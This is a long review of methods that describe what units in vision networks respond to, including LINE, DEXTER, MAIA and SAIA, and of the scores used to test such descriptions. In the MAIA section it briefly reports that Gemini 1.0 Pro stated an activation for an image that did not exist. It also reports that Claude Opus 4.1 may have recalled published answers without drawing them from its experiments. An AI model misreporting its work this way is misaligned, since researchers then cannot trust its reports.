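| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
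| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with a different image model (FLUX) | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| Best starting label, without the search | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE's lead on CoSy was statistically significant in nearly every comparison. The exception was its MAD against CLIP-Dissect in a ResNet18 trained on Places365.

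More than half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect in AUC comes from the starting labels. Picking the ImageNet class with the highest mean activation gives an AUC of 0.90, and the search adds 0.05. The search accounts for more of the lead in MAD, 0.70 of 0.97.

The starting labels also favor LINE in the comparison with CLIP-Dissect, which was run without the ImageNet class names. When Kopf and colleagues included them, CLIP-Dissect came within 0.02 of LINE's 0.97 on the ImageNet ResNet50. The two studies sampled different units, but LINE's advantage on that network may be quite small. Its advantage looks more secure on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where LINE scored 0.94 and CLIP-Dissect scored much lower even with the class names.

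The search found the winning label for about a quarter of the units, and the rest kept an ImageNet class name. An earlier version of the paper reported 22 per cent for networks trained on ImageNet and 38 per cent for a network trained on Places365, where the class names fit the scenes less well. These shares may be slightly too high, because LINE scores the starting labels on photographs and the new ones on generated pictures, which tend to activate output units slightly more.

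In another experiment, the researchers kept only a random tenth of the starting vocabulary. The search then supplied up to 58 per cent of the winning labels. AUC fell by at most 0.06, but MAD fell much further, from 5.63 to 3.74 in the ImageNet ResNet50. The researchers take the small drop in AUC as a sign of robustness. Extending the search from ten rounds to 20 helped somewhat. Scores rose quickly until about round 5, steadily until round 15, and hardly at all after that.

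### Changing the image model

SDXL generates both the images LINE uses to search for a description and those CoSy uses to grade it. Suppose SDXL nearly always includes a mirror in images of weightlifters, and a unit responds to mirrors. LINE would choose "weightlifting", and CoSy would confirm it because the new images would also contain mirrors. Grading with new images protects against descriptions that did well in the search by chance, but not against a bias that SDXL introduces into both sets of images.

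To measure the effect of using the same image model in the search and the benchmark, the researchers repeated the search with FLUX.1, another text-to-image model, and kept SDXL in the benchmark. The average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and the average MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. Both stayed above the rival methods' averages, although the MAD for the ResNet18 trained on Places365 dropped just below the best rival's. Sharing the image model therefore seems to account for about a fifth of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect in AUC and nearly a third of its lead in MAD.

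The drop does not appear to come from FLUX being a weaker image model for this purpose. Across 100 units, FLUX's best concepts produced about as much activation as SDXL's. The average correlation score barely changed, from 0.047 to 0.046, although it rose in some networks and fell in others.

The test cannot detect biases that the two image models share. Both probably learned from similar web images, so both may show weightlifters in similar gyms.

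### Strong activation and a good description

The search clearly improved both CoSy scores but raised the average correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. In three of the six networks, the best starting label had a higher correlation than the label LINE finally chose. Replacing a class name with a concept that activates the unit more strongly therefore did little to improve the description of how the unit responds to photographs in general.

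Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to their scoring rule, which suits AUC and MAD, and suggest that later work might do better with a rule closer to the correlation score. All the correlations are very low. Even a correlation of 0.047 corresponds to about 0.2 per cent of the variation in a unit's activations.

Joining the top three concepts on the scoreboard with "and" raised the average correlation much more, to 0.072. AUC rose slightly, to 0.96. This suggests that a single short label often leaves out part of what a unit responds to. The researchers still prefer single labels, because the joined ones can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

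### Removing the named object

If a unit responds to volcanoes, removing the volcano from a photograph should lower the unit's activation. The researchers tested this with Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that edits pictures from written instructions. They chose photographs that strongly activated a unit in the Places365 ResNet50, used Qwen-Image-Edit to remove the object named in LINE's label, and ran the edited photographs through the network.

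Removing a volcano brought one unit's activation close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. Removing or altering a barometer lowered a third unit's activation. This evidence is useful because the scenes are real photographs, so they don't reflect how SDXL tends to generate images.

Other edits went wrong. In some photographs the model left the object in place, and in others it changed things it should have left alone. For one unit, activation rose after the edit in one of six photographs. The edited pictures also sometimes had a different resolution from the originals, which could lower activations by itself. The researchers noticed this problem when they tried to run the test on more images, and they say someone still has to inspect the results by hand. They give examples but no overall success rate.

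Two controls would make the test more convincing. One is to remove a different object of about the same size from the same photograph. The other is to pass the photograph through the editing model without removing anything, which would show how much the processing alone lowers the activation. These controls are needed because the photographs were among those that activated the unit most strongly, so almost any change is likely to reduce the response.

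### Searching for prompts by gradient

Two earlier methods also search for prompts whose generated images activate a unit, but they use gradient ascent on the prompt. This requires access to the internals of both the vision network and the image model.

In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt instead of its words. The result need not match any real words, so a person usually cannot read it. They used new starting noise at each step so that the prompt would work for many pictures instead of one. For the output unit for bees, the search produced pictures of flowers without bees, which suggests that the network may rely on flowers to recognise bees. In a trial that allowed only real words, the prompt for the same class became "a picture of flower cluster". The search was unstable, and from some starting points it got stuck and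 produced unclear images.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses real words throughout the search. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes phrases of the form "a picture of a … with … and …". The gradient adjusts an extra input to BERT that influences which words it fills in. This signal was too weak by itself, so DEXTER also keeps a record of which words have worked best on average and steers BERT towards them. With prompts of several words, adding this record raised the share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the intended class from 12 to 75 per cent.

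DEXTER's test covered 30 ImageNet classes. People had judged what the network's five most important features for each class showed. In half the classes, all five showed the object itself, and in the other half, all five showed something incidental, such as the background. The table gives the share of 100 generated pictures that the classifier assigned to the class.

| Source of the prompt | Features show the object | Features show something incidental |
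|---|---|---|
| Class name | 86% | 43% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 79% | 41% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 48% | 33% |
| DEXTER | 88% | 63% |

Searching hardly helps when the class name already describes what the network uses, but it helps a good deal when the network relies on something the name leaves out. DiffExplainer's poor result comes from captions, so it shows how much information its prompts lose when converted to words and is weak evidence about its original images.

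DEXTER also writes a report on each class, based on captions of its pictures. To test the reports, the researchers added each report's most prominent visual cue to a plain prompt with the class name. The average share of pictures assigned to the right class rose from 65 to 81 per cent, and for hockey pucks it rose from 0 to 79. For rifles, the cue "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 percentage points, so the classifier apparently does not use that cue.

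### Activation against readability

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE, DEXTER and DiffExplainer on late units of an adversarially trained ResNet50. LINE's images activated the units more strongly than DEXTER's on average, but often less strongly than DiffExplainer's. The researchers argue that gradient methods reach high activations through meaningless visual noise, which LINE avoids because it generates every image from a short phrase.

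DiffExplainer's pictures are harder to read, but they seem to contain more than noise. In a study by Carnemolla and colleagues, 100 crowd workers compared generated pictures with the parts of photographs that activated a unit. They more often found a likeness in shape, texture or colour with DiffExplainer, and in meaning or context with DEXTER. Overall, they found some likeness more often with DEXTER. DiffExplainer's picture may still be more accurate for a unit that responds to a particular texture.

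LINE's labels are easy to read but can be puzzling. For one unit important to the class "daisy", DEXTER's label was "flower" and LINE's was "sulphur-crested cockatoo". This cockatoo is white with a yellow crest, so the unit might respond to white next to yellow, which neither label mentions. For a unit important to "jeep", the labels were "truck" and "european fire salamander". Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the two methods' labels as strongly aligned for the three classes whose features show the object, but even by a generous count, about a third of the 15 pairs of labels for those classes have little in common.

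The running times are similar: LINE takes six to nine minutes per unit, nearly all of it spent generating about 55 images, and DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class. LINE's larger advantage is that it needs less access and memory, so it can use image models through which calculating a gradient would be impractical. Much of the DEXTER team has since dropped gradients too. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) has language models rewrite a prompt according to whether a classifier's score for one class is rising, falling or flat. This requires only the output probabilities, so it could test a commercial classifier available only over the internet, but it describes classes instead of hidden units.

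### Units and concepts that LINE handles poorly

LINE rewards the single strongest concept, so it is poorly suited to units with several unrelated preferences. Once "weightlifting" had the top score for unit 1255, nearly every later proposal was about weights. The full scoreboard describes such a unit better than the final label, and Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend that auditors report it. They also warn that one readable label can make people overconfident that they understand a unit.

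As with CoSy, a correct concept can score badly because SDXL cannot draw it. "Weighted axis" scored 0.16 for unit 1255, but the images generated from it did not clearly show a weighted axis. For such abstract phrases, the random camera angle and lighting often affected the image more than the concept did. The low score still counts against the concept in the search.

The starting labels can also misdirect the search. LINE named one unit "graduation attire", but its pictures activated the unit only weakly compared with DiffExplainer's. The researchers think that none of the ImageNet classes on the scoreboard were related to what the unit actually responds to, so Llama had no useful starting point. Medical and satellite images are likely to be even harder, because both Llama and the image model would need to know the specialised concepts.

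At about 411 seconds per unit, describing all 2,048 units in the last block of the Places365 ResNet50 would take nearly ten days on one graphics card.

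## MAIA and SAIA: agents that generate and edit their own test images

LINE's language model works only from the names and scores of concepts, so it can do little more than suggest another name. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a language model that also accepts images and writes its own experiments on a unit. By contrast with LINE's model, MAIA can examine the pictures, choose what to test next, and change one detail of a picture to find out whether the unit's response changes.

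### Experiments written as code

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its instructions describe a small library of Python functions, and in each round it writes a short program that calls them. With these functions, it can:

- fetch the 15 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most
- generate pictures from prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5
- generate a picture and edit it with InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows written editing instructions
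- ask a separate copy of GPT-4V to describe a picture or summarise what several have in common
- save results for later rounds

For each picture, MAIA receives the unit's activation and a copy that is dark except for the region that activated the unit most. It then revises a list of hypotheses and writes the next program. Its instructions are to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, and then to give a description and one or more short labels. Lad and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, never revises its hypotheses.

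The separate copy of GPT-4V is a precaution. It receives none of the current hypotheses, so they cannot influence how it describes the pictures.

### A unit with formal dress in its top images

An article from MIT (2024) describes this process for one unit. MAIA first fetched the photographs that activated the unit most strongly, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It proposed that the unit might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties. The photographs could not show which, because these things tend to appear together.

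MAIA then generated and edited pictures to test each hypothesis separately. In one test, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the unit's activation rose. This favours the necktie hypothesis, since the face already had a chin and an expression before the edit.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA testing a unit with images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. A strong response to both would suggest that the unit's response to a bow tie doesn't depend on an adult in a suit wearing it.

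### Why an edited pair is stronger evidence

Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 for a portrait of a man in a bow tie and 1 for a random landscape. The tie might cause the difference, but so might the face, the collar or the dark jacket. Generating more pictures of bow ties only partly resolves this, because an image model will usually draw the collar and jacket too.

An edited pair keeps these things the same:

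effect of the edit = activation after the edit − activation before it

If the portrait gives 7 without the tie and 9 with it, the tie adds only 2 in that setting. Most of the difference from the landscape must come from something else in the portrait.

Edits can also create combinations that photographs almost never contain. In one experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a horse, which separates the horns from the animal that normally has them.

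The comparison isolates the tie's effect only if the edit changes nothing else. If InstructPix2Pix also darkens the jacket, that could explain the rise. The unit might also respond to any object at the neck, so adding a scarf instead would be a useful control. Rott Shaham told MIT that the approach lets researchers "determine the specific cause of the neuron's activity", but that would take several edits in different settings. MAIA also edits pictures it has generated, whereas LINE's removal test started from real photographs.

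### Synthetic units with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct description of most real units, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic ones whose selectivity they could set. Each uses Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt names, and SAM, a model that outlines it. A unit for stripes returns the detector's confidence that the picture contains stripes. Some units respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. Others respond to one concept only when another is also present, such as a dog only when there is a leash.

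MAIA investigated these units with the same functions it used on real ones. Eight interpretability researchers did the same for a quarter of the units, writing their own programs. MILAN, the captioning method that did poorly on CoSy, described each unit in one pass from the images that activated it most. Crowd workers then saw the true concept and two descriptions, and chose the one that matched the concept better.

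| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA against human experts | 53% |
| Human experts against MILAN | 83% |

Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the judges slightly preferred MAIA to the experts. They give the 53 per cent a margin of error of a tenth of a percentage point, which would normally require almost a million choices. But the comparison covered only a quarter of the 85 units, and ten workers judged each one, which makes about 210 choices. The margin would then be around seven points, so the result is effectively a tie.

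A tie with experts is still a good result, although the material was fairly easy. The researchers used only concepts that the detector could find reliably, such as hats, pizza and sunglasses. They point out that these synthetic units cannot reproduce the behaviour of edge detectors or of units that respond to the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flowers and bicycle tyres. Real units like these are probably harder to describe.

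### Predicting responses to new images

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of real units predict which new images will activate those units. They took 100 units from each of three networks: the image classifier ResNet-152, DINO (a vision transformer trained without labels), and CLIP's image encoder. The experts again described a quarter of the units.

GPT-4 used each description to write seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated, neutral images. The prompts based on the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the experts formed a single pool of 42 per unit. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 chose the seven prompts in the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model, generated the images, and the researchers averaged the unit's activations on each set.

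Pooling the prompts makes the test harder for incomplete descriptions to pass. If a unit responds to both trains and dogs, GPT-4 might see the label "trains" and choose a prompt about a dog as neutral. The dog image would activate the unit, raise the neutral average and count against the label.

The table gives the average activation for images expected to activate the unit minus the average for neutral images. A larger difference means the descriptions predicted the responses better.

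| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 0.66 | 2.15 | 3.30 |
| CLIP | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

Some of the averages published for DINO do not match the paper's figures for individual layers, so the DINO row uses averages recalculated from the layer figures. On the activating images, the experts' published average is 1.97, almost the same as MAIA's 1.93, but the recalculated average is 2.75.

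MAIA beat MILAN in all three networks. MILAN is the only other automated method in the main text's comparison, but the appendix adds CLIP-Dissect, which, like MILAN, works in one pass. The gap was slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect than for MAIA in ResNet-152 and CLIP, even though the pool apparently contained no prompts written from CLIP-Dissect's labels. MAIA was far ahead in DINO, but nearly all of that lead came from one layer. So the test gives only limited support to the idea that running experiments produces better descriptions than a good one-pass method.

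In some early layers, descriptions predicted responses poorly even when experts wrote them. In the block after ResNet-152's first layer, the activating images for MAIA's descriptions had an average activation of 0.78, barely above the 0.69 for neutral images. For the experts' descriptions, the activating images averaged less than the neutral ones, at 0.46 against 0.64. Descriptions predicted responses better in the first layer itself, where the activating images averaged at least twice as much as the neutral ones for both MAIA and the experts.

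Raw averages also give more weight to units with large activations. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore divided each unit's activations by its 95th-percentile value in two of the networks. The activating images then averaged 1.63 for MAIA and 2.34 for the experts in ResNet-152, and 1.90 for MAIA and 1.40 for the experts in CLIP. Neither difference is very reliable, because there were only about 25 expert descriptions per network.

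A smaller test used no generated images. People read a description and chose which of four sets of ImageNet photographs activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The experts did best in all three networks. Overall, MAIA did somewhat worse than the experts on real units and about as well as them on simple synthetic ones.

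### Finding units that depend on the background

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested whether MAIA's conclusions were useful. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise four breeds of dog in pictures where each breed usually appeared against its own type of background. When the breeds appeared against different backgrounds in the test pictures, the network was right 73.1 per cent of the time.

The researchers picked the 50 most informative units in the last layer and had MAIA investigate each. MAIA kept 22 that, in its tests, responded to a single breed whatever the background. A simple classifier using only those units reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, although MAIA was given no pictures with the breeds and backgrounds mixed evenly. A classifier using units chosen from MILAN's captions reached 78.6 per cent, and random sets of 22 units averaged 70.5 per cent. This is good evidence that MAIA's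 experiments work, because the accuracy does not depend on anyone's opinion of a description.

### Where MAIA goes wrong

MAIA sometimes settles on a conclusion too early. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more than any of the top photographs. It then stopped experimenting and gave a description that fitted that one picture too closely. Its instructions may encourage this mistake, since they tell it to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments. A picture that should activate the unit but doesn't is just as informative.

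The image tools cause other errors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes gives a property to the wrong object, or draws a flag when the prompt asks for a flagpole without one. InstructPix2Pix may fail to remove an object, edit the wrong one or change far too much of the picture. The researchers reduced these failures by telling MAIA to replace objects instead of removing them, for example by swapping a bow tie for a plain shirt.

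Using DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion for MAIA's experiments raised the average activation in the predictive test from 3.56 to 4.64 in ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 in CLIP, but did not improve it in DINO. DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, so part of the gain may come from using the same image model for both the experiments and the test, as with LINE and CoSy.

MAIA also depends heavily on its underlying model. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues tried the open model LLaVA-Next and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in place of GPT-4V. Both often copied example code from the instructions instead of designing a new experiment. Gemini also reported an activation of 14.21 for an image of a cat lying on grass, but no such image existed.

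These models are now old, and later versions of MAIA use newer ones. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran it with GPT-4o, but the first attempt produced no description for about 10 units in a ResNet and 20 in a vision transformer. OpenMAIA, which Camuñas and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop, keeps the general design but uses open models. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew and colleagues object that both agents are complex and hard to interpret, and offer a simpler loop of their own. Their main comparison includes neither agent, so it is unclear what is lost by using the simpler loop.

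### SAIA: testing a conclusion before accepting it

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check to try to prevent early conclusions. Their agent, SAIA, investigates which features a vision model relies on to recognise something, such as whether a classifier's score for "vase" depends on the vase containing flowers. Its experiments are much like MAIA's, but they measure the model's score for an object instead of a hidden unit's activation. SAIA uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

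Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of Claude writes prompts for two sets of pictures. Both sets show the object, but only one has the feature that is supposed to matter. The image model FLUX.1 draws the pictures, and SAIA compares the average scores of the two sets. If the averages are too close, SAIA examines the pictures that contradicted its conclusion and starts a new round of experiments. It can do this up to ten times, but most runs end after two to four rounds.

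In one run, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears more readily in educational settings. The check showed that pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA investigated that instead.

The check is stricter than CoSy's because both sets of pictures contain the object. The pictures still differ in many other ways, so each comparison is weaker than one between an edited pair. Using several varied pictures on each side partly makes up for this.

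### How much the check improves the answers

Li and colleagues built 130 synthetic recognition models, each designed to depend on a known feature of the image. These features are of 18 types, including colour, material, background and the age or sex of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that detects the required feature. For example, a bird-recognition model might give its full score when the bird is on a beach and a lower score elsewhere.

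They measured how well each conclusion predicted the model's scores on 20 new generated pictures, ten with the feature and ten without:

predictiveness = pictures with a high or low score as predicted ÷ 20

Predictiveness rose over successive rounds. SAIA also outperformed both a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and underlying model and the best of ten such agents working independently. The last comparison is important because SAIA gets several attempts, so a fair baseline should get several too.

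The predictiveness measure favours SAIA a little, since it closely resembles the check that SAIA uses to decide when to stop. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the conclusions with the true dependency. For models with strong dependencies, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's conclusion in 59 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the baseline, so SAIA's descriptions themselves seem only modestly better.

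SAIA's advantage was clearer when a model depended on two features at once, such as a bench being both wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both features in four of the five models of this kind, while the MAIA-style agent never did. In the five models where either feature was enough, SAIA found both only once, and the MAIA-style agent again never did.

The check is easy to pass when either feature alone is enough to raise the score. If SAIA concludes that a model prefers wooden benches, it compares wooden benches with benches made of other materials. Unless some of the others are on a beach, the two sets will have very different scores, and SAIA will stop without discovering that the beach also matters. The same problem would affect any unit that responds to several unrelated things.

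SAIA also did worse on dependencies that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when men wear the aprons. Li and colleagues think the underlying model's expectations limit the hypotheses it considers and introduce confirmation bias. The check reduced this problem but did not remove it. They also warn that image models may draw rare subjects poorly, which would make the check unreliable.

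Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to widely used networks. SAIA found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

### Whether extra experiments are worth the cost

Two 2026 studies of language models reached different conclusions about how much an agent gains by running its own experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that explains what individual components of a language model do in a particular task, such as working out who received a drink in a sentence about two people. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Its explanations matched published human ones about as well as those from a model that received a fixed batch of results and answered once. *Automated interpretability and feature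 discovery in language models with agents* reports that repeated testing produced better explanations than a single pass.

Neither study involved images, so the question remains open for MAIA. Haklay and colleagues also found problems with using human explanations as the standard. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, which is roughly the previous word, but in the 150 text samples Haklay and colleagues checked, that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, so it could have given the right answer without learning it from the experiments.

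Expert descriptions of vision units may be wrong or incomplete too, particularly since only one expert described each unit in the MAIA study. New synthetic units avoid this problem and make memorisation much less likely. Haklay and colleagues suggest another test, which needs no human explanations and examines whether components with the same supposed function can replace one another.

Cost also limits the use of these agents. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) judge them too expensive for naming every feature in a large collection, but affordable for the few dozen that a particular classifier needs. They still recommend that a person check the names. The classifier may rely on a correctly named feature for the wrong reason, and someone who knows the subject is more likely to notice.

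## What a high response to generated images verifies

If generated pictures of volcanoes strongly activate a unit, then volcanoes, or at least something in those pictures, can activate it. Most people would take "responds to volcanoes" to also mean that the unit responds fairly weakly when there is no volcano, and perhaps that the network uses it to recognise volcanoes. Whether a test supports either of these further claims depends on its design.

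The last two rows of the table are animal experiments that did not start from a description in words. They are useful for comparison because they measured living neurons.

| Test | Units | Response | Compared with | Threshold | How a set of images is summarised | Suppression tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Macaque V1 and V4 neurons | Predicted by a digital twin | 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles (10th, 5th and 1st for suppression) | Best or median of 15 images (unclear which) | Yes |
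| CoSy | Units in vision networks | Exact | Validation photographs, 50,000 for ImageNet | None | AUC and MAD over 50 images | No |
| SIEVE | Mostly late units in classifiers | Exact | Natural images | 99th percentile | Share of images above the threshold | No |
| LINE's search | Mostly late units in vision networks | Exact | Scores of other concepts | None | Mean of five images | No |
| MAIA's prediction test | Units in three vision networks | Exact | Generated neutral images | None | Mean of seven images on each side | No |
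| SAIA's self-check | A model's score for an object | Exact | Generated images of the object without the feature | A minimum gap between averages | Average of each set | No |
| Walker and colleagues | Mouse V1 neurons | Measured | Best of 5,000 natural patches | Statistical significance | One optimised image per neuron | No |
| Gondur and colleagues | Macaque V4 neurons | Measured | Hundreds of random photographs | None | Median of ten selected photographs | Yes |

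No row in the table combines images generated from text with measured responses from a living neuron. The column on summarising images matters at least as much for judging a description, because the method of summarising determines whether a description can pass when most of its images fail.

### A description that is too narrow

Suppose a unit fires equally strongly for every dog and does not fire for anything else. Dogs appear in 5 per cent of a collection of 50,000 photographs, so the unit fires for 2,500 of them. Someone describes the unit as responding to spaniels, which appear in 250 of those 2,500 photographs.

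Every generated image of a spaniel makes the unit fire, so the activation rate is 100 per cent. The AUC is 0.975, the highest that any description of this unit could reach. The correct description, "dogs", gets the same results, yet "spaniels" leaves out 2,250 of the 2,500 photographs that make the unit fire. Generating more images of spaniels would not expose the mistake, because none of them would show other breeds.

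Real units respond with varying strength, which can make this worse. If spaniels activate the unit slightly more than other dogs do, "spaniels" will get a higher mean activation than "dogs", and a search like LINE's will select it over "dogs".

The hypotheses about monkey neurons could have the same error. For each neuron, the top 5 per cent of the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs is about 60,000 photographs, and Lad and colleagues derived each activating hypothesis from 15. A second feature that drives the neuron almost as strongly might be missing from all 15, and then it would be missing from the generated images too.

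A quick check is to pick 100 photographs at random from all those above the threshold and count how many show what the description names. For the dog unit, about ten would show a spaniel.

### A description that is too broad

Now suppose the description is "animals", and one generated animal in ten is a dog. The activation rate is 10 per cent, which is a clear warning. But best-of-n selection requires only one success, so this description passes about 79 per cent of the time with 15 images (1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79), 96 per cent with 30 and 99.5 per cent with 50. Under this rule, more images make a bad description more likely to pass, when they should make it less likely. If the median activation across the 15 images had to exceed the threshold instead, "animals" would pass about once in 30,000 attempts.

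Best-of-n selection can be legitimate when the image model often draws the prompt badly. If only one picture in 15 shows the right curve, only that picture fairly tests the description, and averaging in the other 14 would mostly measure the image model's mistakes. But someone then has to confirm, without looking at the neuron's responses, which pictures match the description.

### Two sanity checks for scores

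In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues examined how well 18 scores detect these two errors. They begin with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires only for pets. Three scores give different verdicts on four possible descriptions:

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
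| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the unit's activating images that show the described thing. Precision is the share of images showing the described thing that activate the unit. Overlap, usually called intersection over union, is the number of images that both show the described thing and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these, and it is the only one of the three measures that singles out "pet".

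SIEVE's activation rate is essentially precision, measured on generated images. People who judge whether a label fits a unit's top photographs are measuring recall, so they can't tell when a label like "animal" is too broad.

The two sanity checks apply the same idea to thousands of images. Both start from a correct description, represented by labels on the images that show the concept. The missing labels test removes each label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random images until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

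Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. They scaled all scores to between 0 and 1, and counted a score as dropping only if it fell by more than 0.001. A score passed if it dropped for over 90 per cent of units in every version of the checks. The table shows how often some of the scores dropped for the real units.

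| Score | Dropped after labels were removed | Dropped after labels were added | Passes both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC, as CoSy calculates it | 52.8% | 99.99% | No |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

Three other scores pass: cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The paper calls CoSy's version of AUC "inverse AUC". Its plain "AUC" swaps the roles of the unit and the description, and fails when labels are added.

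### Why AUC and MAD miss narrow descriptions

The dog unit shows what goes wrong. Removing half the labels leaves 1,250 dog photographs marked as dogs and puts the other 1,250 among the supposed non-dogs. The marked dogs still activate the unit more strongly than all 47,500 photographs without dogs and exactly as strongly as the 1,250 unmarked ones, so AUC falls only from 1 to 0.987. If the feature appeared in one photograph in a thousand, AUC would fall by only 0.00025. MAD barely changes either, because the marked dogs have the same average activation as before and the unmarked ones are too few to raise the other average much. But the correlation falls from 1 to 0.70.

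Generated images make the problem worse. CoSy uses the same control photographs for every description, so changing "dogs" to "spaniels" affects only the generated pictures. If spaniels and other dogs activate the unit equally, neither AUC nor MAD changes.

This insensitivity also has a purpose, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. Some of the control photographs show the described thing, but nobody has labeled which ones. If the score penalized missing labels, a correct description would lose points because of those photographs. Tests that take their labels from image prompts therefore have to use scores that tolerate missing labels, though Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on such scores alone.

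One remedy is to measure precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combine the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the dog unit, "spaniels" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. "Animals" has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so it also gets 0.18, while "dogs" gets 1. Another team had already used this combination of precision and recall for language models.

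### How far to trust the checks

A real description that is too narrow leaves out a whole kind of thing, such as terriers, rather than random images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the checks on one image classifier with real subcategories and broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They call the results essentially identical, which is fair for the scores in the table but a little generous for some others. For example, the version of AUC that swaps the roles failed both times, but it dropped for 17 per cent of units when the extra labels were random and for 52 per cent when they came from a real broader category.

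They also argue that the two errors cover most of the ways descriptions go wrong. If a unit responds to dogs and trains, the label "dogs" is too narrow. The label "birds" is too broad for a unit that responds to birds only in flight. A label is also too broad if it names something that all the top images happen to share but that does not activate the unit in other images.

A score can pass both checks and still be unreliable. Cosine similarity passes both, but it could barely match units with their correct labels after the researchers added 1 to every activation. It would probably have a similar problem with neurons that have high baseline firing. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the mean first. It was also the best score at ranking correct labels above wrong ones for units whose function is known, though most of these were output units.

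### Simulation scoring

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, brought simulation scoring from language models to vision. A second model uses the description to predict the unit's activation on every image in a large set. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the unit's real activations.

The second model is SigLIP, which estimates how well a text fits an image. The researchers calibrated its output on labelled photographs to approximate the probability that a person would say the concept is present. For a network trained on ImageNet, they scored each description on 10,000 held-out photographs, chosen without regard to the unit's response.

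The table below compares the tests for the dog unit, assuming perfect predictions of which photographs show spaniels, dogs or animals. The last row also assumes that half the photographs show an animal.

| Description | Activation rate | Chance of passing on the best of 15 | AUC | Correlation across all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniels | 100% | 100% | 0.975 | 0.31 |
| Dogs (correct) | 100% | 100% | 0.975 | 1.00 |
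| Animals | 10% | 79% | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Real descriptions do much worse than "dogs" does here. For units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.09 for MILAN's descriptions and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's. Oikarinen and Weng raised the average to 0.38 by describing each unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts.

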